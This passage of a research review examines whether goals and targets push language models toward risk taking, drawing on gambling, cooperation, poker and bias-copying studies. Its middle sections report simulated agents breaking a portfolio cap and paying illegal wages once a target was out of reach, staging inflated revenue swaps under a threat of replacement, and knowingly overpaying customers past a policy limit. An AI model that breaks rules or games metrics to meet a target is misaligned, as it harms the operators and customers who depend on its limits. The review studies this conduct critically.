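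Models also raised their targets during play. By a strict count, the commercial models did so in 37% of investment games with the target sentence alone, and the open models in 25%. With both sentences, the rates were 29% and 31%. In one game, GPT-4o-mini had $200 and set a new target of at least $500. A player that only wanted to reach its original target would have stopped at that point. Comparing these rates with games without the sentence is of little use, because a model that has never named a target can't raise one. But raising a target makes bankruptcy more likely under any betting plan, since a player with $100 can reach $500 at most a fifth of the time in a game that doesn't favour the player.

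The models seem to have kept playing because they were given a target, but to have pursued it rather badly. This still supports the view that the prompt produces the risk taking. It doesn't show that the models worked out which choices were most likely to reach the target.

### Freedom to choose the bet

The best evidence for Lee and colleagues' explanation is that models went bankrupt more often in the slot machine game when they chose their own bets. No model went bankrupt in more than about 3% of games with fixed $10 bets, but the rate ranged from 5% for Gemma to 72% for LLaMA when the models chose how much to bet. Part of this difference is arithmetic, because a model that bets $10 at a time has to lose at least ten bets before its $100 is gone, and in the fixed games the models played between 2 and 9 rounds on average.

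Lee and colleagues therefore ran further games in which the fixed bet was the largest a model could choose. With a limit of $70 and all five sentences in the prompt, Gemini went bankrupt in 20% of games with the fixed bet and 62% of games where it chose its bets, even though it bet less per round in the latter. The bankruptcy rate rose from 0% to 40% for GPT-4o-mini and from 2% to 56% for GPT-4.1-mini.

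An experiment on LLaMA compared three betting rules. The model went bankrupt in 2% of games with a fixed bet of $70, in 5% when it could choose one bet size at the start, and in 85% when it could change its bet every round. In that last case it bet only $31 on average, but it played 16 rounds instead of one or two. After losing $70 of its $100, a model with a fixed bet has to stake the rest or stop, and LLaMA usually stopped. A model that can change its bet can lose a little and keep playing, which leads to bankruptcy in a losing game.

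These results show that being able to adjust the bet matters, but not that autonomy is the reason, because a model that chooses its own bets also has access to small ones. Researchers could separate the effect of autonomy from that of bet size by imposing the sequence of bets that another copy of the model had chosen and letting the model decide only when to stop. If it still went bankrupt less often, choosing the bets would itself be contributing to the risk.

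Freedom to choose bets also had little effect without encouragement from the prompt. With none of the five sentences in the prompt, the two GPT models never went bankrupt at any bet limit, whether or not they chose their bets. The large differences above appeared when the prompt included all five sentences, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the target. But it does suggest that the freedom to choose bets wasn't enough on its own to make the GPT models gamble heavily.

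A sentence in the prompt could also reduce the gambling. Lee and colleagues told models that the game had a negative expected value and that stopping at once would maximise expected value. When models could choose bets of up to $70, this lowered the bankruptcy rate from 32% to 2% for Gemini, from 15% to 0% for Gemma and from 82% to 47% for LLaMA. LLaMA often kept gambling after being told that stopping was best, so the wording of the task can't be the whole explanation, at least for that model.

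### Chasing losses and chasing wins

Loss chasing means betting again, or betting more, to win back losses. Prospect theory would predict this if the models took their starting balance as the reference point, and some replies fit that description. In one investment game, Claude had $66 left, set a target of $100, the amount it had started with, and worked out that it needed to gain $34.

Across all the games, however, the four commercial models reacted more strongly to wins than to losses. After one to five wins in a row, they raised their next bet 14.5% to 22% of the time, compared with 7% to 10% after losses. They also kept playing slightly more often after wins. Lee and colleagues call this win chasing and compare it to gamblers treating their winnings as free money.

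Win chasing doesn't fit the value function with the starting balance as the reference point, because a model that is ahead should become more cautious. It doesn't fit the pursuit of a fixed target either, because bets should then grow after a loss and shrink after a win. A model with $150 and a target of $200 needs to bet $25, and if a loss takes it down to $125, it needs to bet $37.50. Bets could instead grow after a win if the model raises its target or tends to bet a constant share of its balance. The averages combine prompts with and without a target, so they don't show which of these happened.

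Betting again after a loss can also be reasonable. In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), which gave GPT-4.1 personas instead of goals, one slot machine's chance of paying out rose by five percentage points after every loss, so patient play was profitable. Lee and colleagues' machine had fixed odds, but some of their prompts hinted at a hidden pattern. A model that treated the hint as credible had some reason to keep betting.

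### Looking inside the models

Lee and colleagues also looked for signs of risk taking inside LLaMA and Gemma. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. The researchers tested whether hidden states could predict how much of its balance the model was about to bet, after removing the variation explained by the balance and the round number. In the slot machine, the hidden states accounted for about 17% of the remaining variation in Gemma's bets and 11% in LLaMA's.

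The hidden state predicted Gemma's bets better when the prompt asked for a target. Among games with a middling balance, it explained 19% of the variation with the target sentence and 4% without it. This might mean that a target makes the model represent risk more clearly. It could also mean that there was more to predict, since Gemma usually stopped or bet very little when it had no target.

To test whether the pattern behind these predictions causes the bets, Lee and colleagues added it to the hidden state, and the bets did not change. They also built a pattern by comparing the states before unusually large bets with those before unusually small ones. Adding this pattern made the models bet more, and removing it cut the average bet from 6.6% of the balance to 2.8% for Gemma and from 21% to 16% for LLaMA. This is causal evidence that something inside the models affects how much they bet.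 However, the researchers built the pattern from games without a target, so both models could produce it without a target amount in the prompt.

The connection to goals is weaker. As the researchers strengthened the pattern, Gemma's bets rose about 30% faster when the prompt included the target sentence, but more slowly when it included the maximising sentence. LLaMA did not reliably show the same difference. The researchers also copied the output of one of Gemma's layers from a prompt with a target into a prompt without one. Bets stayed at 7% to 8% of the balance, compared with 22% under the target prompt, so the effect of the goal must depend on more than that layer.

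The 2025 version concluded that internal features control the models' behaviour, "not merely" their prompts. But a prompt can affect a model's answer only by changing its internal states. Finding a state that makes a model bet more therefore doesn't show whether training gave the model a lasting tendency to take risks or the target sentence produced a temporary one during the game.

### What the targets leave open

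The models in the gambling study chose their own targets. Asking a model for a target in a casino game almost amounts to asking it to play, because it would have no reason to play if its target equaled its balance. A model that is more inclined to gamble might also choose a higher target, so the size of the shortfall could be a result of the risk taking and not its cause. Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning the target themselves, which they have done mostly in simulated jobs.

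The 2025 version of the paper is less clear about who set the target. Its abstract refers to models setting their own targets, but its appendix gives a goal sentence telling the model to double its money to $200. The revised version gives only the sentence asking the model to choose its own target. An assigned target would be closer to the human goal experiments, so the difference affects how to interpret the early results.

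Under either wording, Lee and colleagues did not vary the shortfall while holding the choice constant, so their results can't show whether target attainment or the value function explains the risk taking. A better design would offer one model the same bets with targets of $110, $150, $200 and $1,000.

The six models are also old. All were released in 2024 or 2025, most of them as small or inexpensive versions, and the newer models in Mikaelson and colleagues' benchmark give more weight to expected value in plain gambles. That result doesn't show whether the newer models would also stop at $100 after setting a target of $200, especially since goal wording made some choices in the benchmark unstable.

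### One sentence in a game of shared risk

Newer evidence that a sentence about goals can change how a model decides comes from a game about cooperation. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave six copies of a model 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool reached 120 units, the players kept their remaining units. If it fell short, they lost them all with a probability that the researchers set anywhere from zero to one. An equal split of the target is 20 units each.

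Paying is worthwhile only if the risk of disaster is high enough. With no risk, every unit paid is wasted. If all players pay an equal share, each is guaranteed to keep 20 units. If nobody pays, each keeps an average of 36 units when the chance of disaster is 10%, but only 4 when it is 90%.

The original prompt told the group that it must reach the target but did not give the individual player a goal. Four of the five models contributed roughly an equal share at every positive level of risk, and four of the five also contributed when there was no risk of disaster. Claude Haiku 4.5, for instance, gave up 20.9 of its 40 units when there was no risk. These models behaved as though their task was to reach the target of 120, regardless of how much they gained by reaching it.

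Games with scripted partners fit the same interpretation. When the other five players never paid, which guaranteed that the group would fail, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite paid an average of 13.6 units while the target was still mathematically possible and 0.2 afterwards. When the others always paid 4, it paid 10.9 units before the pool reached 120 and nothing afterwards. Claude and GPT-5.6 Luna also mostly stopped paying once the result was certain. Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 kept paying, so a rule about the target can't explain every model's behavior.

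Huynh and colleagues then replaced the original wording with neutral language. In a further version, they added that "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff". The table shows the average number of units each player paid.

| Model | No risk, neutral wording | No risk, own payoff added | 10% risk, own payoff added | 90% risk, own payoff added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
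| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Neutral wording alone changed little, but the statement about the player's own payoff almost eliminated the wasted payments by Claude and Gemini and greatly reduced Qwen's. With a 10% risk of disaster, GPT-5.6 Luna paid 7.7 units, down from about 20. It took more risk because the new instruction made the average payoff matter more than the group's target. At 90% risk it still paid its full share.

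This is the reverse of the slot machine result, where a target led models to accept a lower average payoff. Here, a statement about payoff led some models to give up a target that was not worth reaching. In both cases, a sentence changed what the model was trying to achieve. The evidence is limited because Huynh and colleagues tried only one wording of the new goal and ran ten games at each level of risk. That wording also included an instruction to disregard everyone else, so it did more than clarify the objective. Claude and Gemini still paid a full share at 10% risk, which could reflect strong risk aversion or a habit of splitting costs equally.

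When asked separately, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly identified which strategy had the higher average payoff at each level of risk. Poor arithmetic therefore does not explain why they paid almost the same amount at low and high risk under the original prompt. When the prompt said that their own payoff was what mattered, only GPT-5.6 Luna paid much less at low risk than at high risk.

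## Whether an assigned target out of safe reach makes models take more risk

To test the three views against one another, a researcher could offer a model a choice between a sure amount and a gamble, assign it a target, and vary the target from below the sure amount to well above it.

Searches of the research literature up to December 2026 found no experiment on this question. A few studies of plain gambles come close. Other studies give models a simulated job and a target they cannot reach by following the rules. These models often broke a rule or exploited how their results were counted, which is not the same as choosing a riskier option.

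### Near misses in plain gambles

Mikaelson and colleagues' token gamble named no target, although adding one would take only a sentence. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) attaches goals to plain gambles, but the goal is usually to maximise expected value. One item offers $950 for certain or a 99% chance of $10,000, and the correct answer is the gamble, so the item tests only whether a model can identify the option with the higher expected value. If the goal were instead to get at least $900, a model that cared only about reaching it should take the $950, because that always meets the goal and the gamble fails 1% of the time.

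In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, GPT-4.1 played a slot machine as a rich person with $10,000, a middle-income person with $500 or a poor person with $50. The instructions also differed by persona. The rich persona was told to preserve wealth and avoid unnecessary risk, while the poor persona was told to take calculated risks to improve its finances. On average, the rich persona stopped after 1.1 rounds and the poor one after 37.4, out of a maximum of 50. The poor persona also played longest on a machine that returned only 70 cents per dollar on average, although the prompt did not reveal the odds.

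The paper attributes this difference to prospect theory, treating the poor persona as below its reference point. The instruction to take risks is a simpler explanation. The balance, persona and instruction changed together, and none of the instructions named an amount to reach. In the gambling games where models set their own targets, the starting balance and odds were fixed, but the size of the shortfall depended on the model's choices.

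### A return target and a cap on risky positions

The best evidence that an unreachable target changes what models do comes from a test of rule breaking. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) introduced EconSafeBench, a set of simulated economic jobs that models do by calling software tools. In the portfolio job, a model manages a fund with a return target and may not hold more than a fixed share of the fund in any one high-risk asset.

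Ling and colleagues ran this job for 30 periods, with a memory that carried over between periods. The target rose every ten periods, and after the first increase no trade within the cap could meet it. All eight models kept to the cap in the first ten periods. On average, 87.5% of their trades broke it in the next ten periods and 84.0% in the last ten. In a control version where the target stayed at its first level, no model broke the cap.

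The table gives the results by model. It also includes a set of standalone decisions, in which the model had a return objective and nobody asked it to break the cap, and a hiring task with a target of cutting wage costs.

| Model | Cap broken, periods 11–20 | Cap broken, periods 21–30 | Cap broken, single decisions | Illegal wage, periods 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 2% | 0% |
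| GPT-5.4-mini | 100% | 97% | 92% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20% | 45% | 6% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 93% | 55% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 90% | 77% | 31% | 70% |
| Qwen3-Max | 100% | 60% | 19% | 100% |
| GLM-5 | 90% | 100% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 94% | 67% |

Each model played only three runs per version, and the decisions within a run were not independent. For example, a model that broke the cap in period 11 could find that trade in its memory in period 12. Still, the gap between the two versions is too large and too consistent across models to be due to chance.

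The control rules out the passage of time as the cause, but unlike the rising target, a fixed target stays within reach and never gets harder. The hiring job helps to separate the effects of these two differences. In the second stage, its wage target tightened without falling below the legal minimum of 2,320 yuan a month, and no model paid an illegal wage. In the third stage, the target was 2,200 yuan, and five of the eight models paid an illegal wage. This suggests that models broke the rules because they could not otherwise meet the target, not just because it had gotten harder.

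Paying 2,200 yuan, however, is certain to both meet the target and break the law, so it involves no gamble. A model that broke the position cap might likewise have chosen the action that met its target, with extra risk as a side effect.

The extra risk in the portfolio job also comes with a higher average return. Suppose the risky asset returns 12% on average, everything else returns 4%, and the cap is 20% of the fund. The highest average return within the cap is 5.6%, and reaching an average of 7% would require putting 37.5% of the fund into the risky asset. Breaking the cap then raises both the average return and how much returns vary, so it does not show a preference for variable returns in themselves. The models were not maximising the average return with no regard for the cap either, because they would then have broken it from the first period.

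The models seem to have prioritized the target over the cap when the two conflicted. In the threshold scenarios that Mikaelson and colleagues tested, by contrast, a stated limit made models cautious. Those scenarios had no competing target, so the results are compatible. GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 broke the position cap in at least 90% of trades but never paid an illegal wage, which suggests that compliance also depends on how important the rule is.

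### What happened when users asked outright

In the single decisions, Ling and colleagues also had a user ask directly for a trade that would break the cap, and none of the eight models made it. When given only a return objective, the same models broke the cap in 2% to 94% of decisions. A developer who tested only for harmful requests would therefore have found nothing wrong with any of them.

It does not extend to every rule. When a user asked for a wage below the legal minimum, the models agreed in 44% to 100% of the decisions they made, compared with 0% to 25% when they had only a cost objective. So models do not always resist a request to break a rule more than they resist pressure from a target. An explicit request to exceed the cap may have drawn attention to the cap.

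The single decisions and the 30-period runs are also separate tests, so the difference between 0% and 87.5% does not isolate the effect of asking outright. GPT-5.4 broke the cap in 2% of single decisions with a return objective, but in every trade once the rising target was out of reach. A short test with an ordinary objective would have missed the problem in this model too.

### How the portfolio job could test risk taking

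The portfolio job cannot distinguish between the explanations of gambling below a goal, because models could meet the higher targets only by breaking the cap. A slightly different version would be much more useful if it had the model choose between two permitted funds, one returning 5% for certain and the other returning either 10% or nothing with equal probability. Both funds average 5%. The table shows what each explanation predicts the model would choose as the target rises, using the 1992 formula with returns in percentage points.

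| Target | Expected value | Value function | Target attainment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | Indifferent | Certain 5% | Certain 5% |
| 8% | Indifferent | Certain 5%, narrowly | Volatile fund |
| 10% | Indifferent | Volatile fund | Volatile fund |
| 12% | Indifferent | Volatile fund, narrowly | Indifferent |

A model that cared only about reaching its target would switch to the volatile fund as soon as the target passed 5%, while one that followed the value function would wait until about 8.3%. At a target of 8%, the volatile fund can beat the target by 2 points or miss it by 8, and loss aversion weights the possible miss heavily enough that the model stays in the certain fund. At 10%, the volatile fund can no longer beat the target, so only the curvature of the value function affects the choice.

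The original job moved the target across the most important boundary, but it recorded only whether the model stayed within the cap. Its third stage raised the target again, but this shows little about the effect of a larger shortfall because most models were already breaking the cap in nearly every trade. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the main exception, and its rate of breaking the cap rose from 20% to 45%.

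### A revenue target with a threat of replacement

*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in a simulated coffee market, where six firms, each run by a language model, grow, roast and sell coffee. Normally, each firm tries to earn as much as it can over 90 days. The researchers then gave both roasting firms a target for a 30-day run, either $20,000 in revenue or $8,000 in net income. Without a target, no model had reached either figure in 30 days as the first roaster.

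The revenue prompt described the stakes of the target: "Hit it, you keep the role. Miss it, you are replaced." It also said that profit and costs would not count in the evaluation, and it left the method up to the model. GPT-6 Astra ran the first roaster in every run, and one of four models ran the rival roaster. Neither model was told that the other had a target.

On the first day, GPT-6 Astra proposed that the two firms each sell the other its starting stock of 30 kilograms of roasted coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, about 60 times the market price. Each firm would book $30,000 in revenue and end up with the same amount of coffee. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the same target but refused because the trade had no economic substance. The other models usually agreed. The table shows how many runs out of three included a swap at an inflated price.

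| Model running the rival firm | Revenue target | Income target, original accounting changed | Income target, original accounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The original accounting marks leftover stock down to a realistic price at the end of the run, which removes most of the profit from a swap. For the middle column, Sugiura and colleagues switched this rule off. In one of those runs, the two copies of GPT-6 Astra sold each other a kilogram of unroasted coffee for $12,000, and each booked a profit of almost that amount. The last column understates how much the copies exploited the accounting with the rule on, because instead of swapping at extreme prices, they held specialty coffee back from shops and sold it to each other at the highest price the accounting would accept.

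These swaps made success more certain, as target attainment predicts, so they were not gambles. In one run, the rival suggested $800 a kilogram, which would have brought in $24,000 if all 30 kilograms of coffee arrived. GPT-6 Astra raised the price to $1,000 to allow for a short delivery. The firm then needed only 20 kilograms to arrive to reach $20,000, instead of 25.

It is less clear here than in EconSafeBench whether the model broke a rule. The swaps would count as fraud in a real company, but the simulation allowed them, and the revenue prompt excluded every measure except revenue. A literal reading of the instructions supports the trade. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused when given the same prompt, so the instruction alone did not determine the choice.

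When GPT-6 Astra ran both roasters with the revenue target, it made inflated swaps in all three runs. It made none when one added sentence either warned that an auditor would review all trades or stated that empty trades were fraud. The first roaster's average revenue then fell from about $34,500 to just over $17,000, below the target. The model still sacrificed profit for the stated objective. Its firms tried to raise revenue by selling real coffee below cost, and average net income fell from a small profit to a loss of about $2,100 with the audit warning and $3,900 with the fraud statement.

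The comparison with the ordinary version is suggestive but imperfect. Without a target, GPT-6 Astra never messaged the rival roaster, which Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran in those games too. However, the revenue prompt added the threat as well as a target, and it changed the measure of success. The income target kept the original measure but also came with the threat, and neither experiment included a target that honest trading had been shown to reach. A fairer test would combine the same threat with targets of, say, $5,000 and $20,000. To measure risk taking, it would also need to offer the firms a volatile line of business and a steady one with the same average sales.

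### Mild and strong pressure in customer service

Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, varied the pressure to meet targets while keeping the job the same. Five agents, all copies of one model, dealt in turn with complaints from the same customer. Each had targets such as customer satisfaction or quick resolution and could pay up to $20 without approval. Company policy capped the customer's total compensation at $40 a quarter, but no software enforced the cap.

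Agents could raise the satisfaction score by two points out of five by paying $10 to $15 or more, depending on the complaint, while paying nothing lowered it by one. Looking up earlier payments took six simulated minutes, and the target time for most complaints was six to ten minutes. In the strong-pressure version, the prompt emphasized performance more, a dashboard showed the consequences of poor results, and managers sent warnings.

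Ten models each completed three runs at each of two levels of pressure. Total payments exceeded the $40 limit in 47 of the 60 runs. GPT-5.6 Terra exceeded it in the fewest runs, two of six, while Kimi K2.6 and Mistral Large 3 exceeded it in all six. Under strong pressure, agents made larger payments and checked the payment history less often.

Many of the breaches evidently happened under mild pressure. There were only 30 runs at each level, so even if every strong-pressure run broke the limit, at least 17 of the mild ones did too. The study had no version without targets, so it is hard to tell how much of the overspending came from the targets and how much from agents that paid whenever a customer complained.

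Skipping the payment history is a kind of gamble, since the agent does not know whether its payment will break the limit. But it also saves time, which the targets reward directly. Some agents broke the limit knowingly to serve their own targets. In one run, the customer had already received the full $40 allowed when the billing agent read the total and paid another $10. The next agent read that the total was $50 and paid another $15. Neither payment was a gamble, because both agents had seen the total before they paid.

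The strong version changed the consequences of performance but not the distance to a numerical goal, so it cannot show whether agents respond to the size of a shortfall or to being told more forcefully that results matter. Giving agents the same warnings with satisfaction targets of two, four and five points would separate these two explanations. Testing their attitude to risk would also require offering them a choice between a reliable remedy and an uncertain one.

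Other work suggests that pressure does not always make models break rules. *GAIN* (2026) compared models with people in situations where a norm conflicted with a goal, and let them follow the norm, deviate from it or refer the decision to someone else. With a personal incentive to deviate, 20.1% of people did so, up from 10.9% without one. The models deviated less under the same pressure, and GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 were among those that almost never did. GPT-5 also referred 54% to 72% of decisions to someone else under pressure, compared with 31% without it.

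The difference may arise because a personal incentive offers the model something for itself, while a return or revenue target defines its task. Safety training may discourage self-serving behaviour, as *GAIN* suggests, without weakening a model's commitment to its task. If so, the threat of replacement in the coffee market may have mattered less than the target. The models and tasks differ too much to settle this; a coffee roaster, for instance, had nobody to refer its decision to.

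### Fewer chips are not a missed target

The main evidence in the other direction comes from poker. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) had six models play no-limit Texas hold'em, in which players can bet all their chips at any time. Players normally began with 1,000 chips, but in some games the researchers cut one player's stack to 500 or 100. They measured how often that player chose to enter a hand and how often it raised the bet before the first shared cards appeared.

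Most models became more cautious with fewer chips. MiMo-V2.5-Pro had the largest drop in how often it entered hands, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro had clear drops, and Qwen3.6-Plus had a slight one. GPT-5.4 still entered many hands but raised less often when it had only 100 chips. Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed. Rong and colleagues conclude that the models did not take desperate risks when their resources ran low.

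This would count against goal-induced risk taking only if a model with 100 chips was below a goal, and the prompt set no goal. The model's instructions were to choose a legal action and to consider its position, the odds and everyone's remaining chips. It could have compared its 100 chips with the other players' 1,000, but it could equally have treated 100 as its starting point, in which case it had lost nothing.

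Under the rule for birds in winter, which *On the Origin of Risk Sensitivity* (2015) calls the energy budget rule, whether a bird should gamble depends on how its reserves compare with what it needs. A thin bird that needs little more should play safe, while a fat one facing a very cold night may have to gamble. Likewise, a player with 900 chips who must finish with 1,000 is short of a target, but one with 100 who must finish with 80 is not.

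Another result from the same study suggests that the caution had little to do with being behind. In separate games, every player had 1,000 chips, but the big blind, the larger of the two forced bets, rose from 10 to 50, 100 and 200. Most models again entered fewer hands, even though nobody started behind. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro, the share of hands entered fell by almost five percentage points with each increase. A stack of 100 with a big blind of 10 and a stack of 1,000 with a big blind of 100 both equal ten big blinds. In both experiments, the models may have been responding to the size of their stack relative to the big blind.

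Entering fewer hands is also an imperfect measure of caution. Calling a bet of 10 commits 1% of a 1,000-chip stack but 10% of a 100-chip one, so a player can enter fewer hands and still risk a larger share of its chips. A short stack makes some hands less valuable, because a player with 100 chips can win at most 100 from each opponent. Folding a weak hand that might occasionally have won a huge pot with a larger stack could then have the higher expected value. The models broke no rule by folding, and their instructions gave them no reason to reach a particular number of chips.

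The poker results therefore show that having few resources does not by itself make these models reckless. They fit the earlier finding that an agent with a small budget should often play safe while many rounds remain. To test the effect of a goal, the researchers could keep the stack at 100 chips and ask the model to finish with at least 80 in one version and at least 200 in another. The model would have to win chips only in the second version. If it entered more hands there, the size of its stack could not explain the difference, since both versions start with the same stack.

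## Whether the pattern is learned from human text or supplied by the prompt

Models in the portfolio and coffee simulations behaved differently once they could not safely reach a target, but this could reflect their training, the prompt or both. A simpler problem makes these sources easier to tell apart. Suppose a beekeeper has an order for 80 jars of honey. Harvesting today gives 60 jars for certain. Waiting a week gives 80 jars if the weather holds and 40 if it doesn't, with equal probability, so both choices average 60. A control version leaves out the order.

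### Four possible sources

A model that gambles in textbook problems may be recalling a known experiment. If so, the order should make no difference in the beekeeper problem, because nobody has published an answer to it.

If the model has learned a general tendency from text, the order should make it advise waiting more often, even though the story is new and the prompt contains no hint of what people usually do. The tendency should already be present to some degree after pretraining.

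Later training could add or remove such a tendency. A pretrained model and its fine-tuned version would then respond differently to the order.

If the prompt included a remark that most beekeepers wait, or that most harvest, a model that imitates cues in the prompt would advise doing the same. Without such a remark, the order would not affect its advice.

The model might also wait only because it treats the order as pass or fail. An order for 90 jars would remove that reason, because neither choice can fill it. No study has used a problem like this to test all four explanations, so the evidence comes from ordinary bets, framing problems and experiments on models' inner workings.

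### A bias copied from the prompt

In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested imitation by describing human choices in the prompt. They invented two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, that exchange one for one. They told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B that people nevertheless prefer 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, 26 Tenits to 28 Tanas and so on, or the reverse. The models then chose between a sure amount in one currency and a lottery that paid either 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas.

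The lottery was always worth 10 coins, whichever currency it paid. When the sure amount was also 10 coins, 37.5% of the simulated participants took it in the popular currency but not in the other. When the sure amount was only 5 coins, half the lottery's value, 17% still made the same choices.

In another version, the prompt reported only that people prefer 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. Anyone who values the currencies equally would make that choice, so it isn't evidence that people prefer Tenits. The models still favoured Tenits about as strongly as before, and GPT-4o inferred in every session that people prefer Tenits.

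Yechiam and Tarabeih then turned to losses. They described an experiment in which people could accept or refuse a coin toss that won $6 or lost an amount between $2 and $7. The results were invented. In one version people were loss averse, and most refused the toss once the possible loss reached $4. In the other they were gain seeking, and most accepted it even when the possible loss was $6. The models then made the same choices for themselves. With a as the largest loss a model accepted and r as the smallest it refused, Yechiam and Tarabeih estimated lambda as:

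λ = ½(6/a + 6/r)

In another experiment, they replaced the invented results with the abstract of a real meta-analysis of human loss aversion. The table gives the average lambda after each text.

| Text in the prompt | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Invented results, people loss averse | 1.22 to 1.26 | 1.74 |
| Invented results, people gain seeking | 1.07 | 0.93 to 0.94 |
| Abstract reporting a human lambda of 1.96 | 1.79 | 1.17 |
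| Abstract reporting a human lambda of 1.07 | 1.04 | 1.05 |

By this formula, a model that accepts a possible loss of $3 and refuses $4 scores 1.75. Qwen scored 1.74, so it switched from accepting to refusing at almost exactly the same point as the invented participants. The number of participants given in the prompt, 10,583 or 43, made no difference, although a result from 43 people is much weaker evidence of how people in general behave.

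The models copied loss aversion even when the text called it a bias. The meta-analysis with the figure of 1.96 describes the extra weight people give to losses as disproportionate. GPT-4o's lambda was still higher with the meta-analysis in the prompt. It was 1.09 with no paper, 1.79 with the abstract and 1.52 with the full paper.

Yechiam and Tarabeih interpret the 1.09 as slight loss aversion. But a model that followed expected value would score 1.10 if it turned down the even toss at $6 and 0.93 if it accepted. All the scores after the gain-seeking results also fall in or very near that range. So the clearest effect of the texts was to move the models away from expected value when the reported results showed loss aversion.

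In the experiments with real papers, the prompt told the models to answer "using *only* the information provided below", which could reasonably be read as a request to choose as the people in the paper would. The description of the invented results didn't include that instruction, so it is better evidence of spontaneous copying. But when GPT-4o answered all the coin tosses together instead of one at a time, the human results affected its choice only when the possible win and loss were equal.

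These experiments show that a prompt can supply a bias. They can't explain a bias that appears without such a prompt, because the models were clearly loss averse only when the prompt had just described loss-averse people. GPT-4o's training text very probably includes many papers that report strong human loss aversion, but its lambda was close to 1 until one of those papers was in the prompt. Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest that papers on biases could become self-fulfilling prophecies. For this model and these bets, having such papers in the training text was evidently not enough.

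### When the prompt names the experiment

A prompt can also bring out a human pattern without describing it. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) ran classic psychology experiments on language models. Some prompts named the experiment, for example by telling the model it was in a study on anchoring bias, and others presented the same task as routine work. Bose also used either the textbook version of each experiment or one with the same structure but invented details.

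The table gives results for gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and the human figures that Bose used for comparison. Conformity is the share of answers that follow an obviously wrong group. Anchoring is how far estimates move with an irrelevant number, where 100% means they move as much as the number does. The sunk-cost effect is how much more willing respondents are to continue a failing project after money has gone into it.

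| Effect | People | Textbook, unnamed | Textbook, named | Invented, unnamed | Invented, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 37% | 0% | 83% | 0% | 39% |
| Framing | 50 points | 2 points | 62 points | 2 points | 79 points |
| Anchoring | 49% | 0% | 0% | 95% | 101% |
| Sunk cost | 35 points | 0 points | 0 points | 0 points | 0 points |

Framing and conformity effects appeared only when the prompt named the experiment. Without the name, gpt-oss-120B chose the sure option almost every time, whether the problem was worded as a gain or a loss. When the prompt included the name, the model chose the sure option in 99% of gain versions of the textbook problem and 38% of loss versions.

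Simple recall of the textbook result cannot explain this, because the framing effect was larger with invented content. The model may instead have learned what a framing experiment usually finds and applied that to a new story. The experiment's name in the prompt could also have worked as an instruction to behave like a participant. To tell these explanations apart, Bose suggests giving the model the wrong name for the experiment. If the prompt called a framing problem a conformity study and the framing effect still appeared, the name would not be the cause.

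Anchoring had a different cause. The model ignored the irrelevant number when it knew the answer and relied on it almost completely when the quantity was invented. Bose points out that relying on the number may be sensible in the second case, since it was the only information available.

Bose ran seven experiments. In the fifth, on favouritism towards one's own group, the model often refused to answer, which left each condition with a different selection of replies. Two more did not work as designed. In one, a sentence about the model's personality determined nearly every choice. In the other, the model had to estimate how many others shared its opinion, but the "others" were copies of the same model and mostly agreed.

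The framing result comes from only one model and one story of each kind. It also conflicts with Chandramouli and Gernand, who found that all six of their models responded strongly to loss wording in prompts that never named the experiment. One possible reason is that gpt-oss-120B is a reasoning model, while Chandramouli and Gernand had their models answer directly. Their stories about a fund, a storm and a wildfire also kept the famous outbreak problem's 600 units and its safe option of saving a third, so a model might have recognised the experiment without the name. They could not test whether any model had seen their scenarios before.

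Researchers could use unfamiliar quantities, leave out words such as "experiment" and "risk taking", and name the experiment only in a separate condition. If the beekeeper's order mattered only when the prompt mentioned research on goals and risk, the model would probably be reproducing what it had learned about such research.

### The original problem and an edited one

Comparing a famous problem with an edited version is another way to look for recall. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* tested Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text, on the original and edited versions of a framing problem, 1,000 times each. Half of the runs used gain wording and half loss wording, and the order of the options varied.

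In the original problem, loss wording raised the average probability of the risky option from roughly 5% to 40%, the 34-point rise mentioned earlier. In the edited problem, it lowered that probability from roughly 31% to 21%. The probability usually stayed below 50%, so Jev almost never chose the risky option, doing so in 15 of the 500 loss versions of the original problem and in none of the edited ones. Recording only choices would have shown almost no framing effect in either problem.

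Jev's probabilities moved in the human direction only on the famous wording, which fits recall. But if recall were the only cause, the edited problem would have shown no effect. Instead the effect reversed, so something else in the edited story must have made a difference.

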